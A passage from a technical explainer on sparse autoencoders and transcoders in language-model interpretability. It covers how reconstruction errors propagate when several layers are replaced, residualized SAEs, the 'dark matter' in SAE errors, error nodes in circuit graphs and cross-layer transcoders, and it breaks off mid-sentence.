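This is an extreme case of saturation. With a single SAE at layer 4 or 8, the altered model agreed with the original on the most likely token less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent with the SAE at layer 30. Such heavy damage from one layer suggests that the early SAEs were badly matched to the model or to the test. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* attributes the pattern largely to how the model and its SAEs were trained. The figures are therefore better evidence about saturation than about how well features can represent Llama's early layers.

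The encoder is another source of nonlinearity, because features switch on and off. For example, an upstream error might lower the input to a JumpReLU feature by 0.1, where the feature has a threshold of 1.0 and a decoder direction of length 1. If the input was 3.0, the feature's contribution to the reconstruction falls by 0.1. If it was 1.05, the feature switches off and its contribution falls by 1.05, more than ten times the incoming error. If it was 0.5, the feature was already inactive and this part of the error disappears. An SAE can therefore amplify some upstream errors and filter out others.

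An SAE may also work less well on a stream that an earlier SAE has altered. The researchers who found that GPT-2 Small SAEs break down on long passages also tested this briefly. They replaced the stream at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, ran the original layers from there, and recorded the altered stream at each later layer. They then ran each later SAE on that altered stream and compared its squared error and L0 with those on the unaltered stream. They used only the first 100 tokens of each text to keep the problem with long passages from affecting the results.

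Replacing an early layer tended to raise the reconstruction error of later SAEs. The error rose sharply at layer 9 whichever earlier layer was replaced, and the increase was particularly bad at layer 3 when layer 2 was replaced. Most replacements also raised the L0 of later SAEs, so their reconstructions used more features but were less accurate. Replacements usually shortened the stream slightly at later layers, but replacing layer 0 lengthened it at all later layers, and layer 11 tended to have a longer stream after any replacement.

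The researchers said that they did not robustly understand these results, but suggested that layer 9 might perform some essential function that all the earlier SAEs fail to capture. The test replaced only one layer at a time, so it did not measure how several SAEs together affect the loss. It does show that a dictionary's fresh error $\epsilon_{\ell+1}$ depends on the errors already in the stream. In a joint run, a dictionary's L0 may also differ from the value in its single-layer test. A TopK SAE's L0 cannot rise above a fixed limit, so any extra difficulty has to appear as reconstruction error.

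### Residualized autoencoders

Poduval and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of joint replacement on the residual stream. Their residualized SAEs address the overlap between layers. A linear map can predict much of a later layer's stream from an earlier layer's, so SAEs trained separately on each layer use some of their active features to represent information that earlier layers' SAEs already represent.

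The team first chooses a few layers. Writing $r_m$ for the stream at the $m$-th chosen layer, it fits an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, from each chosen layer to the next:

$$r_{m+1} \approx A_m r_m + c_m.$$

The fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights, on 500,000 tokens. The SAE for the later layer learns only the remainder, $u_{m+1} = r_{m+1} - (A_m r_m + c_m)$. To reconstruct the full stream, the method starts from the previous layer's reconstruction, applies the map, and adds the SAE's output:

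$$\hat r_{m+1} = A_m \hat r_m + c_m + \hat u_{m+1}.$$

The first chosen layer has no predecessor, so its SAE learns the stream itself, minus the average.

Subtracting the reconstruction from the original shows how errors accumulate under clean inputs:

$$r_{m+1} - \hat r_{m+1} = A_m (r_m - \hat r_m) + (u_{m+1} - \hat u_{m+1}).$$

This is the same recursion as before, with the fitted map in place of the Jacobian, and here it is exact.

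When errors can propagate, the method subtracts $A_m \hat r_m + c_m$ from the incoming stream and gives the SAE the difference. Suppose the stream is a single number, equal to 10 at one chosen layer and 9.5 at the next, and the map multiplies by 0.9. The map predicts 9 at the second layer, which leaves a remainder of 0.5. If the first SAE reconstructs 9 instead of 10, and the layers in between respond as the map predicts, the stream reaches the next chosen layer as 8.6. An ordinary SAE would have to encode 8.6 instead of 9.5. With a residualized SAE, the method subtracts 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the encoder receives 0.5, as in training. The final reconstruction is still 8.6, so the upstream error remains, but it doesn't give the encoder an unfamiliar input.

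How well this works depends on how accurately the map predicts the real layers' response to reconstruction errors. The team fits the map to the natural variation between activations, but reconstruction errors may lie in directions along which activations vary little in ordinary text, and the map could be inaccurate there.

The team compared residualized SAEs with ordinary ones at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, allowing *k* = 40, 80, 160 or 320 active features per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, they fixed *k* at 160 and tried three sets of layers between layers 2 and 26, spaced four, six or eight layers apart. Every dictionary had 65,536 features and was trained on 500 million tokens.

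On Pythia, the residualized SAEs explained less of the stream's variance than ordinary SAEs at every *k* (78.0 to 86.4 percent, compared with 82.3 to 90.2 percent), but they had lower loss under clean inputs at every *k*. Their lowest clean-input loss, at *k* = 320, was 2.398 nats. This is 0.138 nats above the original model's loss of 2.260, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 13 percent.

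Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualized SAEs put more of their capacity into the directions that later layers use. However, the clean-input comparison is flawed because it gives the residualized SAEs a larger budget of active features, which may explain some of their advantage. Only the last ordinary SAE affects the loss in that comparison, because its output overwrites the others, and it has at most 320 active features per token. The residualized reconstruction at layer 18 combines the outputs of all four dictionaries, so it can use as many as 1,280. If the explained variance is an average over the four layers, it also includes reconstructions that don't affect the ordinary SAEs' loss, so explained variance and loss need not agree.

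The error-propagating results avoid this problem. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better at low *k*, but residualized SAEs did better at *k* = 160 and 320. The team attributes the low-*k* result to residualized SAEs with too few active features not encoding information that the chain of affine maps cannot restore. Another possible reason is that the maps carry forward errors from earlier layers, whereas an ordinary SAE encodes the whole stream again at each layer and may drop errors that do not resemble any of its features.

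On Gemma, residualized SAEs did better than ordinary ones with all three sets of layers. When errors could propagate, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, while residualized SAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, about half as much. Ordinary SAEs therefore reduced the geometric mean probability of the correct token to between 9 and 20 percent of its original value, although at most seven of the model's 42 layers had an SAE. Even residualized SAEs reduced it to between 34 and 48 percent.

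The residualized SAEs also increased the loss at least 12 times as much as they did with clean inputs. The difference measures how much worse the original layers and the later encoders perform on an altered stream.

Residualizing improved the features for some purposes but not others. A simple classifier using only the five most useful features recovered a text's labels slightly more accurately from residualized SAEs than from ordinary ones (87.9 percent compared with 84.9 percent on Pythia at *k* = 40), although the gap had almost closed by *k* = 320. Ordinary SAEs usually did better on a test of whether switching off features can remove an irrelevant attribute while preserving the useful information.

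### Why the joint loss can be smaller than the sum

For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, Poduval and colleagues found large negative overinteraction, meaning that the loss from replacing all four layers together was much smaller than the sum of the losses from replacing each one alone. The effect was largest at low *k*. For residualized SAEs, overinteraction was much closer to zero from *k* = 80 upwards.

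Saturation would produce this pattern. At *k* = 40, each SAE represents a stream of about two thousand dimensions with 40 active features, so each one may raise the loss considerably on its own, leaving less room for it to rise when the others are added. The separate losses shrink as *k* increases, so saturation should matter less, which fits the weaker effect at higher *k*.

Overlap between the dictionaries could also make the overinteraction negative, even if the errors are small. Suppose the stream carries one piece of information from layer 6 to layer 12, the SAEs at both layers omit it, and losing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats. Each single-layer run loses it once, so the separate losses add up to 0.2 nats. In the joint run, the SAE at layer 6 removes the information, so the SAE at layer 12 has nothing left to remove. The joint loss is 0.1 nats and the overinteraction is −0.1.

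The same shared blind spot would have the opposite effect if the errors added together. Suppose two MLPs each write the same vector to the stream, each sparse replacement omits that vector, and each omission alone raises the loss by 0.1 nats. Together they leave an error twice as long, which in the small-error approximation raises the loss by 0.4 nats. The overinteraction is the excess over the sum of the separate increases, here +0.2 nats. Whether shared errors make the joint increase smaller or larger than that sum can therefore depend on whether the replacements overwrite the stream or add to it. Transcoders add to it, so a result about residual-stream SAEs, which overwrite it, does not carry over to them.

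There is some evidence that dictionaries at different layers overlap a good deal. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduced "Staircase SAEs", in which the SAE at each layer can use all the features available to earlier layers plus a new set of its own. Between 55 and 75 percent of the features active at a layer came from earlier layers. The design encourages reuse, so this figure may not hold for SAEs trained independently. But each layer had its own encoder biases and could have learned to keep the older features switched off, so their continued use suggests that they still helped describe the stream.

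In Pythia, residualizing made the learned directions less redundant. At *k* = 80, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its closest match (1 means identical) was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. Residualizing also brought the overinteraction closer to zero, as one would expect if overlap were part of the cause. But the method changes both the encoders' inputs and the single-layer losses, so the comparison cannot show how much of the negative overinteraction comes from overlap and how much from saturation. Measuring the overinteraction on SAEs with a very small single-layer loss would help, since saturation should then be negligible.

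These results make the common claim that errors "compound" harder to assess, because the word has two meanings. It can mean that an error can grow on its way to the output, which happens in the early layers of Llama-3-8B but not in the late ones. It can also mean that several replacements together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. With ordinary SAEs on Pythia, the combined loss is smaller than that sum.

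Joint replacement can fail even if neither claim is true. If replacing each of seven layers separately raised the loss by 0.3 nats, the increases would add up to 2.1 nats without any interaction. Even if interaction between the layers reduced that total by 1 nat, the loss would still rise by 1.1 nats, far too much for a model meant to replace the original.

When overinteraction is near zero, a researcher can estimate the joint loss from single-layer tests, but the set of dictionaries isn't necessarily good. At *k* = 80 on Pythia, the losses from residualized SAEs were much closer to additive than those from ordinary SAEs, but the residualized SAEs had not yet overtaken the ordinary ones on joint loss.

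### Has anyone replaced every layer?

No one appears to have published the loss when SAEs replace the residual stream after every layer of a full-sized language model. Poduval and colleagues replaced seven layers in Gemma-2-9B, a sixth of the total, and extrapolating from those would be risky. SAEs at neighboring layers may overlap more than SAEs four layers apart, in which case each extra SAE would increase the loss by less, but each one also adds a new error.

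The closest case is a toy model in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a four-layer network with a 64-dimensional stream that predicts the text of Shakespeare one character at a time. The researchers placed an SAE before and after every layer, substituted all the reconstructions in the same run, and called the resulting increase in loss the "compound cross-entropy loss increase". They plotted it against the total number of active features for two kinds of model, one with ordinary training and one whose training also rewarded activations that SAEs can reconstruct easily. The second kind did better overall. The post does not compare the compound loss with the sum of the single-layer losses, so it does not show whether the losses from separate layers add up.

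*Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* describes another four-layer Shakespeare model, with an SAE on the embeddings and one after each layer. Each of the five SAEs raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats with about 10 active features, so the separate increases sum to less than 0.25 nats. But when the researchers traced how features influence one another, they reset the activations to their original values before each next layer to keep the errors from compounding. The joint loss increase could be above or below 0.25 nats.

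Studies of larger models also tend to keep the original activations available. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs after all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with almost 426,000 features in total, but adds each reconstruction error back to the residual stream. The model's predictions are therefore identical to the original's until the researchers switch something off, however good the dictionaries are. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single SAE on the activations of all layers, but measures loss and KL by replacing only one layer at a time.

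Experiments that keep or remove the reconstruction errors provide some indirect evidence. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) looked for small sets of features that explain how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Its method treats each reconstruction error as a separate component, called an error node. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any set of features could perform. Removing only those from attention and the MLPs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of choosing the features.

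Removing all the residual-stream error nodes leaves only features in the stream at every layer that has an SAE, which is close to a full replacement. But the test covers a single grammatical task and also switches off most of the features, so the damage is hard to compare with a loss increase on ordinary text. It does show that even the choice between a singular and a plural verb depends heavily on the part of the stream that the SAEs leave out.

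## What is in the part that features leave out?

The verb-agreement experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* shows that a model can depend heavily on what its SAEs leave out, but not why. The reconstruction errors might contain information the model needs, or any disturbance of the same size might do just as much harm. One way to tell which is to compare each reconstruction with a random vector equally far from the original activation.

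### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, a researcher ran this comparison on GPT-2 Small with about two million tokens. One layer at a time, the researcher replaced every activation in the residual stream, first with its SAE reconstruction and then with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors and raised the loss by two to four times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

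SAE reconstructions do more damage than random vectors, and two simple explanations for this failed. The reconstructions are often shorter than the original vectors, but shortening the originals by the same amount, without changing their direction, caused almost no KL divergence. Reconstruction errors might also reinforce one another across token positions, unlike independent random errors. But when the researcher changed only one token's activation, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage at that token as a random vector.

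The damage also varied a lot between tokens. The researcher compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

The researcher also suggested a reason to distrust the comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the rest may have little effect on the model's output. Suppose later layers respond to only $k$ of the stream's $n$ dimensions, and to all $k$ equally. On average, a fraction $k/n$ of a random error's squared length lies in those dimensions. If both errors are small, an SAE error entirely within them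 would cause $n/k$ times as much KL divergence as a random error of the same length. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, so later layers would produce a ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 if they used only about 170 to 350 of them.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic random errors. In one version, they used the difference between two other real activations, picked at random, as the direction of the error. In another, they drew the two vectors from a normal distribution fitted to the real activations. They confirmed the original gap for evenly spread random directions, but with either new baseline the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. It was almost the same at layer 6, but at other layers the match varied considerably, and they could not explain why.

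SAE errors in GPT-2 Small are therefore probably not unusually destructive for their size, but they are not harmless. A model distinguishes texts by the differences between real activations, so an error that does as much damage as such a difference probably affects directions that the model uses. The comparison covers only the average damage, so it can't show whether the errors follow a pattern.

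### How much of the error is predictable?

If the errors were pure noise, knowing the activation would not help to predict them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on 329 pretrained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix $B$ so that

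$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx,$$

using 150,000 activations, and then measured how well it predicted the errors on another 97,000. The matrix accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features.

An SAE's error can be partly linear in the activation. Suppose an activation has three independent coordinates with variances of 4, 4 and 2. The SAE reproduces the first two with unpredictable errors of variance 0.5 each and always outputs zero for the third. The total variance of the error is 3, of which 2 comes from the third coordinate. $B$ can copy that coordinate from the activation, so two thirds of the error is linear. A large linear part suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn some subspace of the activations.

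$B$'s predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activations, so $B$ was doing more than correcting for reconstructions that are too short, a common fault in early SAEs. The reconstructions in this study were about 10 percent shorter than the originals, but if $B$ had only been making up the missing length, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1.

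The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A single weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length for most SAEs, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the errors consist largely of features the SAE has not learned. Suppose those missing features have perpendicular directions $d_i$ of length 1, and that each is either off or active at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the error is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active ones. The overlap of $x$ with $d_i$ is $s_i$ when the feature is active and zero otherwise, so

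$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i s_i\,(x \cdot d_i),$$

which is linear in $x$. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the relation would only be approximate.

### What a larger dictionary removes

If the errors consisted only of missing features, a large enough dictionary would eliminate them. Gao and colleagues found that, as their dictionaries grew, the squared error approached a floor above zero instead. Engels and colleagues looked for what makes up this floor by comparing SAEs of different sizes, all with about 60 active features per token, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For a dictionary of $W$ features, the unexplained fraction of the variance roughly followed

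$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

Adding the linear prediction $Bx$ to the reconstruction lowered the unexplained fraction to about 0.122, regardless of dictionary size. This remainder is the nonlinear error.

The two fits divide the unexplained variance into three parts. The first shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it presumably comes from features that larger dictionaries learn. The second is predictable from the activation but doesn't shrink, and the third is nonlinear.

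| Features in the dictionary | Shrinks with size | Linear, does not shrink | Nonlinear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 18.6 |

*Unexplained variance as a percentage of the total, calculated from the fitted curves.*

A dictionary 64 times as large cuts the unexplained variance by less than a third, and the nonlinear share of it rises from 39 to 56 percent. The last row is much less certain because it assumes that trends measured on dictionaries of up to about a million features continue indefinitely. The split also depends on the layer and on the number of active features. At some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little in larger dictionaries, and allowing more active features also reduced it.

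Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicts a larger SAE's squared error on that token well. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAE's dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error on each token hardly changed.

### Is the nonlinear part different in kind?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ in content by training a new SAE on each, using the errors of one SAE with about 16,000 features. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the SAE trained on the linear part. Its features were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation. All three results fit their view that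 the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

However, the differences are small. An SAE could still explain 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear part, so sparse features can describe some of its structure. The results support a difference of degree better than a sharp division between missing features and everything else.

The nonlinear part affects the model's predictions. The team replaced activations at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each addition removed a share of the loss increase roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part perhaps removed slightly more. A larger dictionary would therefore still leave a part of the error that increases the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

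One test suggests that the encoder's choice of features is not the main cause of the nonlinear error. The team kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that picks features for each activation one at a time, using the same number of features as before. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent, but the fitted value for the nonlinear part fell only from 12.2 to 11.7 percent. The test is not conclusive, because gradient pursuit does not always find the best possible set of features.

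### Error nodes in circuit graphs

The unexplained part becomes a practical problem when researchers try to trace how a model reached an answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* treats both features and reconstruction errors as nodes in a graph. It scores each node by estimating how the output would change if the node took its value from a contrasting prompt. For verb agreement, it might estimate how far the model's output on "The teacher" would shift from "has" to "have" if a node took its value from "The teachers".

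A high score on an error node is harder to interpret than one on a feature node, which holds a single number and usually has a label. An error node holds a vector that combines everything the SAE missed at that layer and position, and its score does not show which part of the vector matters.

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues describe a local replacement model, which adds each reconstruction error back so that its output on one prompt exactly matches the original model's. These errors appear in the graphs as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If that input is 5, with 2 from other features and 3 from error nodes, the graph accounts for all of it, but a researcher can trace only the 2 from features further back.

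Engels and colleagues could linearly predict between 6 and 10 percent of the layer 20 SAE's error from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into that layer. A graph could attribute that share to earlier features, but most of the error would remain unexplained.

### Repairing a grammar circuit

A later study of Gemma-2-2B examined the error nodes in one such graph, for the task of choosing the verb in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate go", where the verb must agree with "girls" and not with the nearer noun. In the published graph, error nodes in the earlier layers mostly influenced other error nodes, but one at layer 17 fed directly into a layer-18 feature for plural subjects, the most important feature up to that point.

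The researchers measured performance with a faithfulness score,

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. $M$ is the original model, $C$ is the model with some nodes fixed at their average values, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node fixed in this way. A score of 1 means that performance has not changed.

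This score is unreliable when the original model barely prefers the correct form, because the denominator is then close to zero. Extreme scores on such prompts distorted the average over the original set of 50,538. Keeping only the 16,433 prompts on which the model was confident lowered the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

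On the filtered prompts, the researchers fixed the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their averages at every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored some features to their values in the original model to see which would raise the score. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone had no effect. Restoring the 25 most important features at layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and doing the same at both layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. When they restored features at every layer from 16 to 21, as few as three per layer were enough to recover faithfulness fully.

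The errors mattered most in the middle of the network. Removing error nodes from four neighboring layers at a time did the most damage at layers 14 to 17, and very little when the group started at layer 18 or later. Removing them from all of layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. This fits the idea that the model uses the errors to compute a fairly small group of later features and then relies mainly on those features. But other parts of a model can compensate for a removed node, so a small effect does not prove that the node is normally unused.

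The repair is weak evidence about what the errors contain. The restored features take values that the original model computed with its errors in place, so restoring them gives the altered model the result of the missing step. This would repair the damage whether that step used ordinary features missing from the dictionary or something that no dictionary could represent. The experiment also covers only one grammatical construction in one model.

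### What might the errors contain?

These experiments show that SAE errors depend systematically on the activation and that changing the errors can change what a model does. Several explanations of what the errors contain remain possible, and more than one may be correct.

The best-supported explanation is that the dictionary is missing many features, since part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow. Explained variance is a poor guide to how many are missing. In a synthetic test with known true features, SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only the most frequent 9 percent of the features.

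Engels and colleagues propose two further sources of error. An activation might contain a dense component, which no short list of features can describe, and the SAE might introduce errors when it reconstructs the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear error comes mostly from missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly from the errors the SAE introduces. To test whether their method could separate the two, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, hid some of the features, and added known amounts of noise either to the activations or to a second round of reconstructions. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90.

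The method failed when the artificial activations were built from random vectors instead. The explanation therefore depends on real activations being enough like sums of SAE features, which is in some doubt. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations closely resemble real ones only if the combined features have realistic sparsity and similarity to one another. Even then, small changes to the artificial activations affected the model more than small changes to real ones. Real activations thus have some structure that a list of active features doesn't capture.

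Another proposal is that the errors hold logical combinations of simpler properties, which might be too rare for an SAE to learn. The Gemma-2-2B researchers tested this with sentences such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine". They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to detect whether exactly one of two properties held, such as the speaker being Alice and the statement being true. The probes did better on the errors than on the SAE's reconstructions, but so did probes for the simple properties. On other datasets, probes seemed to do better on the errors than even on the full residual stream. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the probes with a more reliable method, so they called the results inconclusive.

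For the grammar circuit, the same researchers favored cross-layer superposition, the hypothesis that the model builds up some features over several layers. An SAE at any one layer might not capture an unfinished feature, so the partial results would remain in the error until a later layer completed it. The researchers found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss an ordinary feature for something as common as verb agreement. They also considered whether the errors might contain older, redundant mechanisms left over from training, but thought this unlikely because removing the errors did so much damage.

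They first hypothesized that the errors served only to build the single plural-subject feature, but restoring that feature did nothing. To test a broader version of the hypothesis, they tried to train a crosscoder, a sparse network that represents activations from many layers with one shared set of features. It might have identified the unfinished versions of features, but many of its own features never activated, its reconstructions did not improve as hoped, and the attempt stalled. They proposed that a working crosscoder could show which features are already present, in weaker form, at the layers where the error nodes matter most. Restoring only those features should then repair the circuit more efficiently than restoring the highest-scoring features at each layer.

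## Do transcoders replace the network better than autoencoders?

Transcoders in every layer appear to damage a language model less than SAEs on the residual stream, mainly because the transcoders replace only what the MLPs add to the stream.

In the 2024 discussion, a single SAE on GPT-2 Small's residual stream raised the loss by up to 0.3 nats. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the model's MLPs at once with transcoders trained only to match activations, the KL divergence was 0.33. Loss increase and KL divergence are not identical measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a full set of transcoders degrades the model's predictions about as much as the most damaging single SAE.

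### Transcoders and SAEs on the same MLP

A fairer test compares transcoders and SAEs at the same point in the network. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran this test in *DifFRACT* on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. At three depths, they trained each kind of dictionary on the MLP that processes the image and on the one that processes the text. The transcoders and SAEs had the same architecture and were trained in the same way to produce the MLP's output. The SAE's encoder received that output, while the transcoder's encoder received only the MLP's input.

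With the same number of active features, the transcoders' reconstruction error was about the same as the SAEs' or slightly lower in all six comparisons, even though the SAEs were given the vector they had to reproduce. The transcoders had to compute that vector, the MLP's output, from the MLP's input.

This test covered one MLP at a time, with inputs from the original model. The result might differ with every layer replaced, because errors from earlier layers would alter the residual stream. An SAE on an MLP's output leaves the MLP running, so it encodes the real MLP's response to the altered stream. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike those in its training data. A full set of MLP-output SAEs might therefore preserve the model's predictions better than a full set of transcoders, but it would explain less of the computation.

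### Features that write to many layers

Like SAEs, per-layer transcoders need a separate version of a feature in each layer's dictionary if the model builds up or repeats that feature over several layers. The researchers who studied the grammar circuit suspected that their model did this. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues avoids the duplication by letting a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

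Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the original MLP's output there. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell),$$

and the reconstruction of the MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

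A feature at layer 3 has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. It can therefore write something different at each layer, but always in proportion to the same activation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error of all layers together plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

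Here $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the norm of the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one, and $c$ sets how steeply the penalty rises. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, a feature's penalty on a token never exceeds $\lambda$, however active the feature is and however many layers it writes to.

This penalty pushes the CLT toward merging repeated features. Suppose seven MLPs in a row strengthen the same signal. Seven separate features, all strongly active, would add nearly $7\lambda$ to the penalty, while a single feature that writes to all seven layers adds at most $\lambda$.

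Ameisen and colleagues found such a case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". With a PLT at every layer, the graph of influences between features contained a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With the CLT, these collapsed into features at layer 1. The connection between a CLT feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ gathers everything that $s$ writes on the way:

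$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle.$$

Multiplying $V_{st}$ by the activation of $s$ gives the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream. Attention can carry further contributions from one position to another. The average path from the prompt's tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, both with 10 million features.

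Short paths are easier to read and less likely to be missing a feature. If each feature in a path had a 10 percent chance of being missing from the dictionary, a researcher could trace a seven-feature path to its start only 48 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a one-feature path.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also hide steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph showed none of this. If the original model does work this way, the CLT reaches the same output by a different route, and only perturbation tests can reveal the difference.

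CLTs also take more compute than PLTs. In a model with 17 MLPs, a CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, so it needs five times as many weights as a PLT feature, which has one of each. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs still gave better replacement models when both used the same amount of compute.

### Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model

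In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported a test of full replacement in a small 18-layer language model. They trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features. The largest had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. The model's first layer has no MLP, so if the 88 covers all 17 remaining layers, as the definition suggests, an average of only about five features become active at each layer. A layer's reconstruction can still draw on more than five, because features from earlier layers also contribute to it.

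They also trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. The largest had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 percent with 235 features active per token. It left almost twice as much unexplained as the small model's CLT, even though it had three times as many features and used more of them on each token.

The team then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer network, left attention in place, and ran this full replacement model under the error-propagating protocol. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts resembling the training text. The match rate rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

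The choice of prompts strongly affects this figure. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. Confident predictions keep their top rank more easily, so agreement on all text would probably be higher. But excluding incorrect predictions raises the figure, because a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

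A 50 percent match is far better than chance, given a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. But a replacement model that predicts a different token at half of these points would soon produce different text from the original, so it is still a poor substitute.

### Adding the errors back

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues studied individual prompts with the local replacement model instead. To build it, they first ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the reconstruction error of every MLP at every token position,

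$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell.$$

The local model keeps all of these fixed and computes each MLP's output as $\hat y^\ell + e^\ell$.

With $e$ added at each layer, the replacement network's output has to match the original's exactly. The first encoder receives the same stream as in the original run, so it produces the same features and the same $\hat y$. Adding $e$ turns $\hat y$ into the original MLP output $y$, so the next layer also receives the original stream. The same argument applies to every layer up to the last.

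The local model matches the original's prediction exactly, however poor the dictionary is. If no feature is ever active, every reconstruction is zero and every error is the whole MLP output. The local model still reproduces the prediction perfectly because it stores every MLP's output as a constant, which explains nothing. An exact match therefore shows only that the researcher implemented the local model correctly.

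The local model is still useful for tracing because each feature's input is a sum of contributions. The remaining question is how much of that sum comes from the errors.

### How much influence starts in the errors?

Ameisen and colleagues answer it with two scores computed from the graph of these contributions. They take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The entries of $A^2$ give the influence that passes through paths of two steps, those of $A^3$ through paths of three, and so on. The total is

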